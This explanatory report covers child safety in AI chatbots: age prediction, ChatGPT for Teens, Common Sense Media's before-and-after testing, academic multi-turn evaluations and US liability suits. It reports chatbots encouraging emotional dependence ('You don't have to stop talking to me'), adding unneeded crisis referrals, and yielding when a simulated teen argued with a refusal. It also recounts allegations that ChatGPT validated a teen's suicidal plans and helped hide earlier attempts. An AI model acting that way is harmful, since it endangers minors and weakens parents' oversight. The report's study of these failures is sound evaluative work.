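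Age prediction also affects the privacy of people it never flags, because the company has to analyse everyone's behaviour to find the minors. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age only after she verifies it through Persona, an outside company. Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but not the images, though users still have to trust Persona. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode who saw verification as an invasion of their privacy. A teenager might also get around verification by having an older sibling take the selfie.

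OpenAI had published no error rates for its age prediction by August 2026, as Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media pointed out in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. The *Journal* put ChatGPT's under-18 users at about 100 million a week, so 12% would be about 12 million. Fewer than that probably got the adult version, since minors who state their true age go into teen mode anyway.

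Young children often talk to chatbots instead of typing, and models can misjudge their ages from speech. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models could judge the ages of children under 13 from recordings. Between 2.5% and 42.5% of the models' answers put a child above 13. Each model that gave answers also mistook some children aged 5 to 11 for adults. One model's provider replaced it with a successor that refused almost every question about age, which shows that an age check built on another company's model can stop working after an update.

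*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) proposes a system that estimates a user's age from the conversation alone. It first decides whether age matters in that conversation. If it does, the system returns an estimate, a confidence score and the supporting passages. This could spare most users an age estimate, but software would still have to scan every conversation to decide which ones need one.

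### What six developers allow

Developers change their rules for minors often, so each entry below applies to the date shown.

| Developer | Who may use the chatbot | Main protection specific to minors | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | From 13, with a parent's permission | Teen mode, with optional parental controls | November 2026 |
| Google (Gemini) | From 13, and younger children through parent-supervised accounts | Parents can switch Gemini off on supervised accounts | 2025 |
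| Meta (Meta AI) | From 13 | Teenagers lose access to AI characters but keep the assistant | January 2026 |
| Character.AI | From 13 | No open-ended chat for under-18s | November 2025 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | From 18 | Anthropic closes accounts that it finds belong to minors | December 2025 |
| xAI (Grok) | From 13, with a parent's permission | Optional Kids Mode with content filters | Late 2025 |

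Meta also introduced alerts to parents about teenagers' self-harm conversations before OpenAI launched its teen mode, according to iGeeksBlog's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens*.

Excluding minors altogether spares a company from designing a version for them, but it depends on the same age checks as a teen mode, and mistakes do more harm. An adult flagged by mistake loses the chatbot entirely, which gives the company a reason to flag fewer accounts, and it then misses more minors. Minors who get past the checks use the adult version, because there is no other. Some do get in: 3% of American teenagers told Pew they used Claude, which is restricted to adults. Exclusion also denies the chatbot to teenagers who would benefit from it.

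### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a set of instructions, filters and interface features for the ChatGPT accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds, not a separate app or model. OpenAI applies it automatically if users state an age in that range or its system estimates that they are under 18. The launch added reminders that steer pupils towards step-by-step homework help instead of finished answers, and warnings before they upload sensitive images. Teenagers also get break reminders and cues that ChatGPT is an AI.

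OpenAI updated the under-18 section of its Model Spec at the same time. Under the new rules, the model must not claim to have feelings or be conscious, and must not call itself a minor's friend unprompted. It also must not engage in first-person sexual or violent role-play with minors, even if it isn't graphic. These rules address emotional reliance much more directly than a filter for forbidden words could, but OpenAI still has to get the model to follow them.

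OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025 (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can block ChatGPT at set hours ("Quiet Hours") and switch off features such as voice and image generation. The parent cannot read the chats, but OpenAI alerts the parent if trained reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating, or if it closes the teenager's account over violence. The alert gives the type of concern but no transcript, which is a reasonable compromise between safety and the teenager's privacy.

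The main weakness of the current protections is that families have to opt in. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, argue from experience with social media that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand them or don't adopt them. A teenager can also end the parent's control at any time by unlinking the accounts. An alert to a parent can put a teenager in more danger if the parent is hurting her.

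The alerts have also been slow. When Common Sense Media tested them in November 2025, they took between 24 and more than 48 hours to arrive, and some never came. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget before the August launch that full-time employees review all flagged content and that the company aims to notify parents within an hour.

### Common Sense Media's test before and after the launch

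Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT "High Risk" in October 2025 and its mental health support "Unacceptable Risk" that November. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute then tested ChatGPT before and after the August launch, using the same kinds of accounts. Testers ran about 2,000 prompts between 13 July and 17 August 2026 and about as many between 25 August and 28 September. The institute published the results on 7 October and rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

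In the most careful part of the test, three child and adolescent psychiatrists first read 390 mental health prompts and judged that 201 warranted a crisis resource. Testers then sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent, and recorded what each reply to those 201 contained.

| The reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
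| Referral to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch. The overall referral rate fell from 77% to 74%, a difference of only about six prompts that could easily be chance. The drop in replies naming a hotline was larger, at about 20 prompts, and was concentrated in a few subjects. On depression, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. On suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%, though the share offering any resource stayed at 88%. On substance use, the share naming a hotline rose from 4% to 58%.

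Most of the ChatGPT replies with a "missed" referral still told the teenager to talk to a trusted adult. After the launch, about 52 of the 201 replies contained no resource, but only about 12 of the 201 failed to mention a trusted adult, so at least about 40 of the 52 gave this advice. It is useful for many teenagers, but not for one who is afraid of the adults at home.

ChatGPT also gave crisis resources when they weren't needed. The experts thought that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder warranted one, but ChatGPT responded to 27 of them with one. A teenager who sees such referrals constantly may stop reading them.

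#### What worked

ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual role-play prompt in the test, before and after the launch. It generally did not provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food, and the hotlines it named were current. Clinical reviewers judged much of its crisis advice sound, and in some areas better than before. Its advice on friendships, family conflict, coming out and puberty was generally suitable for teenagers.

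The rules against acting like a friend had much less effect. Testers sent 168 prompts about ordinary teenage life and relationships from a 13-year-old's account and a 17-year-old's, and most replies were functionally the same as before the launch. When one tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, ChatGPT accepted their concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT reliably suggested turning to a trusted adult when testers described a risk from another person, but rarely when the risk was their attachment to ChatGPT itself.

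The launch also made replies harder to read. Their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth on identical mental health prompts, even though they were about half as long. Testers detected no difference between the replies 13- and 17-year-olds received.

ChatGPT interrupted one simulated psychosis conversation to ask which of two replies the tester preferred, saying this was feedback on a new version. This suggests OpenAI collects such comparisons from accounts registered to minors, even during a crisis.

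#### The missing alerts

Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, each linked to a parent, to find out what triggers a parental alert. No parent received one, even though the testers posed as teenagers who explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour.

Older accounts did produce some alerts. Before the launch, an account with 541 crisis-level prompts produced two, one three hours after the first such disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, an account with 251 such prompts also produced two, both within an hour of testing on those subjects. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on accumulated history than on how serious a conversation is.

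OpenAI replied that alerts can work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours, and it updated a help page to mention the delay. The institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, so the delay explains some of the missing alerts but not all.

The institute's explanation is also uncertain because it rests on four alerts, all from accounts that had been in use for weeks. Those accounts differed from the new ones in age as well as in their history of crisis conversations. Researchers could test the explanation better by linking the accounts, waiting a few days and then making the first disclosure. Whatever the cause, a parent who links accounts because she is worried may not get an alert that night.

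#### Adult accounts, time limits and breaks

Testers also registered several accounts with an age of 19 but used them as young teenagers would. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as middle-school homework and told ChatGPT they were 13. It sometimes repeated this age in its replies, but it didn't switch any account to teen mode. A week may be too short for a system that looks for patterns over time, and a handful of accounts can't establish an error rate. Even so, a developer has little excuse for ignoring a user who says she is 13. A parent who sees the chatbot acknowledge her daughter's age might also assume the teen protections are on.

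Teenagers can easily get around some controls. Changing a device's time zone bypassed Quiet Hours. A parent can also schedule hours in which new chats start in a tutoring mode, but the teenager can leave that mode by deleting a short tag from the message box.

Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, each in a conversation of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of one conversation, so a teenager who starts a new chat every twenty minutes could go all evening without one. A reminder is also easy to dismiss, and the test did not measure whether teenagers who see one stop chatting.

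#### How far the results go

OpenAI disputed the findings and said the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges several limits to its testing. It tested the two versions one after the other, so a change in the underlying model could explain any difference between them. All the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area. The institute did not test voice, images, group chats or personalised styles, or calculate how closely the reviewers agreed.

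These limits weaken the claim that teen mode made some things worse. They matter less for the finding that ChatGPT missed about a quarter of warranted referrals, because it did so in both periods. The rating also depends on a strict standard. ChatGPT had to offer a resource at least 95% of the time for each of five severe harms, and it fell short on three.

### What safety systems look for

Developers also run content classifiers, programs that label messages or replies as dangerous so the company can block or review them. A classifier can find only what its categories describe. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, examined 174 categories from 17 published classifiers, usage policies and child-safety tests. Of these, 104 describe the model's output, 25 the user's intent, and 15 the user's situation or the effect on the user. The other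 30 have definitions too vague to classify. No category covers a child revealing that someone is hurting them.

Egal and Taskin then wrote five messages based on research into how children disclose abuse, and sent each to six consumer chatbots in August 2026. All six recognised the danger when a child described abuse of a named friend and asked how to keep it secret, but none replied as well to a child who asked for help with homework and mentioned in passing something that suggested violence at home. None of the 30 replies met the highest standard, which was to ask an open question inviting the child to say more.

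The test is very small, and companies may have unpublished internal categories. A classifier sensitive enough to catch children's disclosures of abuse would also flag thousands of ordinary complaints about parents. Most classifiers are built to block content, but blocking a child's message about abuse would make things worse. Before building the classifier, a developer would need to decide what should happen when it correctly detects a disclosure.

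### Safety over many turns

Teenagers often reveal a problem bit by bit, but many safety tests judge one reply to one clear message. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured how much this matters. They worked with three mental health support workers to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, each with five warning signs. The user asked for help with everyday tasks over 21 messages and revealed the warning signs either one at a time along the way or all at once at the end. Two of the support workers set the minimum acceptable reply for each case.

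| Model | Acceptable replies, signs given together | Acceptable replies, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers expected almost the same reply in both conditions, so the drop is a failure of the models, not a sign that the scattered version was less serious. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, given more than 7,400 conversations. But the researchers tested the models without the instructions and classifiers that companies add to their products, and did not tell the models that the user was a minor. Anthropic made the two models that did best but does not allow minors to use its chatbot, so a minimum age is a poor guide to how safely a model would treat a teenager.

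Telling a chatbot that the user is a teenager helps. For *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with 12 clinicians to write 106 scenarios, then expanded them into 983 versions in which a simulated teenager reveals more or less, accepts or declines help, or argues with a refusal. They ran 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbots. Half included instructions, adapted from OpenAI's under-18 principles, that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to put a teenager's safety first. Another AI model graded each conversation against 22 criteria.

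| | Failures without the instructions | Failures with them |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The instructions worked much better for telling a model what to avoid than for getting it to notice something. Minors whom age prediction fails to identify lose this protection, because the developer will not give the model those instructions. With the instructions, failure rates varied widely between products, from 7.5% for a version of Meta's Muse Spark to 43.6% for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash.

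The limits weakened when the simulated teenager argued with a refusal. Chatbots without the instructions became 11.8 percentage points more likely to fail on diagnosing a mental health condition, and those with the instructions still became 9.9 points more likely. In some models' saved reasoning, Mock and colleagues found that noticing a risk was often not enough to prevent a failure. Replies failed 58% of the time when the reasoning noted the risk but did not plan all the required steps, compared with 66% when it missed the risk and 14% when it planned every step.

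The headline rates make chatbots look worse than they would in an ordinary conversation, because a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario. No real teenagers took part. The automated grader agreed only moderately with clinicians about the quality of replies, although it did better at judging which criteria applied. The comparison between the two sets of instructions is more reliable than any single rate because the same grader judged both.

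### What experts value beyond refusal

Many child-safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts, count a refusal as a safe answer. *CAREBench* (2026) measures whether a reply makes an early-stage risk to a child, such as an adult's attempt to isolate her, easier to act on. It leaves out excessive refusal, on the grounds that developers' other tests already penalise it. That is sensible if a developer runs both kinds of test, but a chatbot that refused everything could do very well on *CAREBench* alone.

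Cha and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners and showed each of them two or three messages from young people in trouble, with two chatbot replies to each message. The practitioners often saw refusal as a harm in itself. One said that a child who has always heard that nobody will help may take a refusal as confirmation. Another reply was harmful even though it contained nothing forbidden. A 14-year-old had asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and the chatbot suggested gifts.

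The practitioners preferred replies that named the danger in plain words, asked about the child's situation before giving advice, and directed the child to a person who could help. One said that chatbots "should be a bridge to humans". They also wanted short replies that put the most important point first. But they disagreed about particular cases. One thought that telling a child to speak to her mother could be very dangerous in that child's circumstances, while another endorsed the advice. A benchmark with a single correct answer would not show that disagreement.

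Researchers also need test messages that sound as if children wrote them. For *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), researchers had a model play a 7- to 11-year-old over five turns, and human reviewers rated 70% of a sample of its questions as clearly childlike. Most of the rest were close, but small differences in wording could matter if a chatbot estimates users' ages from their writing.

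The practitioners' wish for more questions conflicts with efforts to make chatbots less engaging. Before ChatGPT for Teens, nearly every reply to a prompt that warranted a crisis referral contained a question, often about whether the teenager was in immediate danger. After the launch, only 13% did, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute, but invitations to keep chatting remained. A developer that wants to discourage dependence should remove the invitations and keep the safety questions. It would need to measure the two separately to know whether it had succeeded.

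## When are developers liable for harm to minors?

To win damages, a family must usually prove that the developer's carelessness, or a defect in its product, harmed their child. A chatbot missing a warning sign in a test does not make its developer liable for damages. American families began bringing such claims against chatbot developers in 2024, and states followed in 2026. The best-known cases have settled or are still awaiting trial. The rulings so far mostly concern which claims may go ahead, and none establishes that a chatbot caused a child's death.

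### The main cases

Megan Garcia brought the first wrongful-death suit in October 2024, against Character.AI's developer, its two founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died that February at 14. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out her allegations, which a judge assumes are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case early. She alleged that Sewell downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and up. He became attached to characters from *Game of Thrones*, spent more time alone and left his basketball team. His therapist did not know about the chatbot and blamed social media. He exchanged messages with one of the characters moments before his death.

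In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue, though Futurism reports that she dismissed the allegation that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. In January 2026, before any jury had tested Garcia's account, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' suits. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the agreement also covers cases in Colorado, New York and Texas.

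The parents of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 at 16, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. According to the complaint, as summarised in Verfassungsblog's *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens* (2025), Adam began using ChatGPT for homework and later confided suicidal plans to it. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT validated his thoughts and helped him hide earlier attempts from his family, and that OpenAI's logs recorded 213 mentions of suicide. His parents want compensation and a court order for safeguards such as age verification. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

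On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge coordinated the Raine case with 11 other California suits as proceeding No. 5431 (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026), so that one judge can handle their shared legal questions and requests for OpenAI's internal documents. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused any challenge to whether the claims are legally valid. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that only two of the eight cases in the original request concern minors, Adam Raine and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. Much of the law on teenagers and ChatGPT may therefore come from cases about adults.

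By July there were about two dozen suits. Lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, in litigation that could last years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). By early December, the court had apparently neither published a ruling on whether the claims are valid nor set a trial date.

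States have sued separately, starting with Kentucky's case against Character.AI in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit*, 2026). Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts, using the same outside lawyers and long identical passages. Four private suits also reached the San Francisco court that day, one day after the class action over children's data.

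One of the four cases is about Mathias Habib, who died at 15. His family's lawyers allege in a Tech Justice Law press release (2026) that ChatGPT, without prompting, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. They expect the case to join the coordinated proceeding.

### Duty and foreseeability

The law generally requires people who create a risk to take reasonable care, but it seldom requires bystanders to rescue anyone. Families therefore argue that the company created the risk by building a product to draw their child in, while developers prefer to argue that the crisis began elsewhere and the chatbot merely failed to stop it.

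In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal man to a professional. A developer could rely on *Nally* if its chatbot only failed to give a suicidal child a hotline number. The precedent is much less useful against an allegation that the chatbot encouraged the child, because the company would then have added to the danger.

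Whether a developer has a duty also depends on what it could foresee. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence is weaker when the person in danger is the user and has repeatedly told the chatbot so in messages that the company stores.

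Foreseeability depends on what a company knew, or should have known, at the time. OpenAI published its estimate of how many users were suicidal in October 2025, six months after Adam Raine died. His parents can't use that figure by itself to prove what the company knew in April. They can argue that OpenAI should have known, since it was already searching conversations for fraud and could have searched for distress. Families harmed after October 2025 will find foreseeability easier to prove.

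Garcia made a similar argument about Google. She alleged that its researchers had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words, and that Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot by the same two founders, citing its safety and fairness policies.

A developer that owes a duty to a child doesn't necessarily owe one to everyone who pays for harm to her, such as her school. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that in November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over social media and children's mental health. A California school that hired more counsellors because its pupils depend on chatbots would face the same obstacle if it sued the developer.

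### Breach and the cost of a safeguard

The classic test of whether a company took reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand wrote that leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose that a safeguard would cost a developer $2 million a year. The chatbot has 5 million users under 18, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of suffering a harm that a court would value at $10 million. All these figures are invented. The expected loss is

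5,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × $10,000,000 = $50,000,000.

Leaving out the safeguard is negligent because it would save the company $2 million but expose children to an expected loss of $50 million. This comparison assumes that the safeguard would prevent the entire loss, but preventing just 4% of that loss would be enough to cover the safeguard's cost.

The calculation needs a probability, and nobody has a reliable one for chatbots. The next table changes only that figure.

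| Yearly chance for each minor | Expected cases a year | Expected loss | Result of leaving out the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | $500 million | Negligent |
| 1 in 1 million | 5 | $50 million | Negligent |
| 1 in 25 million | 0.2 | $2 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.05 | $0.5 million | Not negligent |

The company would need a long time to learn from experience which row is right. At the break-even rate, it would expect one case every five years. If it saw no cases among all 5 million minors in a year, the rule of three would exclude only rates above 3 in 5 million, so an expected loss of up to $30 million would still be possible.

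In a negligence case, the claimant has to prove the breach, so the company benefits when the probability of harm is unknown, even if it never tried to find out. A court can partly correct for this by treating investigation itself as a precaution. If a $200,000 study could have shown that the chance of harm was closer to one in a million than one in 100 million, a reasonable company would probably have paid for it. A developer also cannot defend itself merely by pointing to what competitors do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most tugs had none.

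The burden of a safeguard can also be hard to estimate. The Raines argue that OpenAI already had the technology it needed, because ChatGPT blocks requests for copyrighted material but did not end conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). That suggests the safeguard would cost little money. But ending a conversation, unlike refusing to print a song's lyrics, may hurt a teenager who has no one else to tell. The formula should count that harm as part of the burden, and researchers haven't measured it either.

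Claimants in four of the eight original California cases try to avoid the calculation by relying on negligence *per se*, which lets them use the violation of a safety law as proof of carelessness. The plaintiffs' petition cites the state's criminal laws on involuntary manslaughter and on encouraging suicide. Prosecutors normally apply these laws to people who meant to encourage a death or were grossly careless, so the families would have to show that a company's design decisions amount to similar conduct.

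### Defective design

Families can also sue under strict product liability, which requires them to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. They must first persuade the court that a chatbot is a product.

American courts disagree about whether software is a product. Verfassungsblog describes a New Jersey ruling that a tool for predicting defendants' behaviour wasn't a product because it gave information, and a Florida ruling that a ride-share app was a product because its design distracted drivers. New EU liability rules classify software as a product.

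Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app", as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her. Under this distinction, a missing age check is clearly a product defect and a character's opinion about death is not. The features that families complain about most are harder to classify. The California petition lists memory, human mannerisms, flattery and constant availability. A chatbot's warmth is hard to classify because it is a design decision that users experience only through the chatbot's words.

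The ruling came from a federal trial court applying Florida law, so it doesn't bind the state judge in San Francisco. A Los Angeles judge held in 2023 that social media platforms were services, not products, though she let negligence claims against them continue. That explains why the Raines pleaded both product liability and negligence.

If a chatbot is a product, California recognises two tests for a defect in its design.

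#### Consumer expectations

Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The Raines rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). A jury can conclude without statistics that parents don't expect a homework tool to help a child hide a suicide attempt.

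California's supreme court ruled in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the consumer expectations test applies only where everyday experience lets ordinary users judge how safe a design should be. OpenAI could argue that people have no settled expectations of a product this new. The families could answer that the company created expectations itself by telling parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers.

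#### Risk and utility

Under the risk-utility test, which California courts call risk-benefit, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors consider how serious and likely the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what users would have lost with it. Many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design was available.

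For some complaints, a safer alternative is easy to show. Mock and colleagues found that giving chatbots written instructions about teenage users sharply reduced failures on emotional dependence, and such instructions cost little. A claim based on a chatbot's memory would be weaker, because no one has shown that removing memory makes teenagers safer.

Under California's rule in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Unlike in negligence, missing evidence about the risks then counts against the developer instead of the family. A developer that has never studied its effect on minors would have little evidence to show the jury.

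Law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST, objects to strict liability for AI. He argues that courts see the injury but not the benefits spread among other users, and so may discourage systems that do far more good than harm. This is a fair warning about juries, but it is less persuasive against the risk-utility test, under which the developer can offer evidence of those benefits.

### Failure to warn

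A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning about a danger that the maker knew of or could have discovered. Chatbots commonly display a notice that they can make mistakes, but this doesn't warn parents that their child may fall in love with a chatbot.

The family must also show that a warning would have made a difference. A 14-year-old who is attached to a character might well ignore a warning, but his parents might not. Sewell Setzer's parents had already taken him to a therapist and confiscated his phone, so they would probably have acted on a warning about Character.AI. This favours warning parents, which a developer can't do if it has no contact with them.

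Parental alerts could create a new kind of claim. Someone who offers protection and leads others to rely on it can be liable for providing it carelessly, even if they had no duty to offer it. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT's alerts often failed to arrive. A parent who relaxed her own checks because of the alerts would have an argument that was unavailable before they launched in September 2025. But the law should not discourage companies from offering such tools, and courts may excuse some good-faith failures.

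### Causation when a death is a suicide

Most of these cases will probably depend on causation. In its answer in the Raine case, filed in November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but argued that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's two main grounds as being that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also argued that he had misused the product, because its terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent and barred everyone from using it for self-harm.

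The parents' account of the chats and OpenAI's can both be true, because a chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still make things worse in other replies. The jury would have to decide whether the harmful replies were a substantial factor in the death, which is California's usual standard for causation. A death can have several such factors, so an earlier illness does not excuse a company that made the illness worse. However, the company can cite that illness to argue that the death would have happened anyway.

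The Habib complaint seems designed to counter this argument. It describes a healthy boy with no history of mental health problems and says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. These are still allegations, and the lack of a known cause does not show that ChatGPT was the cause.

In the California social media litigation, companies and teenagers also argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes (Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*). Families that sue over a chatbot can expect similarly painful disputes over which details of their own lives jurors may hear.

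Statistics will seldom settle an individual case. In the earlier example of a version that raised serious distress from 1% to 1.1% a month, ten of every 11 distressed users would have been distressed anyway. A distressed girl could not use these numbers to show that the version had probably caused her distress, as a court requires. She would need more specific evidence, which chat logs can provide. Where the messages themselves are damning, logs give chatbot claimants a better record of events than most social media claimants have, but a child who slowly stopped seeing her friends has much weaker proof.

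Suicide cases face a further obstacle because courts traditionally treated suicide as a free act that breaks the chain between someone's carelessness and the death. They made exceptions where the defendant had custody of the person or had caused a mental state in which she couldn't control the impulse. A 14-year-old's lawyers can argue that a child in crisis is not making a free adult choice. They can also argue that if a design is careless precisely because it may encourage suicidal children, the company should be liable for a resulting suicide. That seems the better view, but courts have not yet settled the question for chatbots.

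### Harm that is purely psychological

The wrongful-death suits get the most attention, but far more minors are likely to suffer anxiety, lost sleep or dependence. In negligence cases, courts are reluctant to compensate psychological harm on its own, because nearly everyone suffers some and it is easy to exaggerate. California generally requires serious distress and a relationship or undertaking that made the defendant responsible for the claimant's feelings. A companion chatbot sold for emotional support fits the second requirement better than a search tool does.

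A girl could have a realistic claim if she has a diagnosed disorder, treatment bills and a record of nightly use, but probably not if she is only lonelier than she would otherwise have been, even if an expert believes her. Parents usually cannot recover damages for their distress at discovering what a chatbot told their child, because courts tend to limit such claims to relatives who witnessed the injury as it happened. A claim for intentional infliction of distress avoids some of these limits but requires outrageous conduct, and it was the part of Garcia's case that failed.

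Private suits are a poor way to deal with mild harm to many children, because the damages in each case would not cover the cost of experts and no single child can prove that a chatbot caused the harm.

### What the states have to prove

State consumer-protection suits avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation. In *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's main claim is that OpenAI broke the state's law on deceptive and unfair practices by presenting ChatGPT as safe and trustworthy. To win on deception, a state has to show that the company's statements were likely to mislead consumers, but it doesn't need to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

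The complaint alleges that ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13 in Florida and that minors have become addicted to a tool that feigns compassion to collect their data. It also calls ChatGPT a public nuisance, a harm to the community that a court can order stopped. It seeks to hold Altman personally liable because he allegedly chose which features to release. Florida says it is making no federal claims, probably to keep the case in state court.

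The eight October suits also focus on promises of safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix. They cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app, and they present the models' flattery and imitation of emotion as ways to build dependence. Iowa's suit also includes a claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents. Counting Florida's suit, nine state courts will now consider many of the same allegations and may rule differently.

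OpenAI disputes the states' allegations and could argue that much of its marketing is too vague to be false. "Safety is core to our mission" is an aspiration, and courts often allow companies to make general boasts. A specific statement to parents about what the controls do would be easier to test.

Money from a successful state suit normally goes to the state, unless the court orders refunds. Families would benefit mainly from changes to the product.

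### Free speech

Character.AI's main defence was the First Amendment. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, the company's motion to dismiss argued that courts had consistently rejected claims against media companies over allegedly harmful speech, even where a minor had died. One precedent in the case is *Watters v. TSR* (1989), in which a mother who blamed *Dungeons & Dragons* for her son's suicide lost her lawsuit.

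Judge Conway accepted part of the argument, holding that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech, because the defendants had compared it to video games and social media without explaining "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The settlement makes it unlikely that an appeals court will ever review her ruling.

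Critics think the judge in *Garcia* was wrong. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that words that answer a user's questions are speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) concludes that current doctrine protects AI-generated content despite its harms, but regrets where that doctrine has led. The Supreme Court also held in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) that minors have a right to buy violent video games, so speech doesn't lose its protection because the audience is young.

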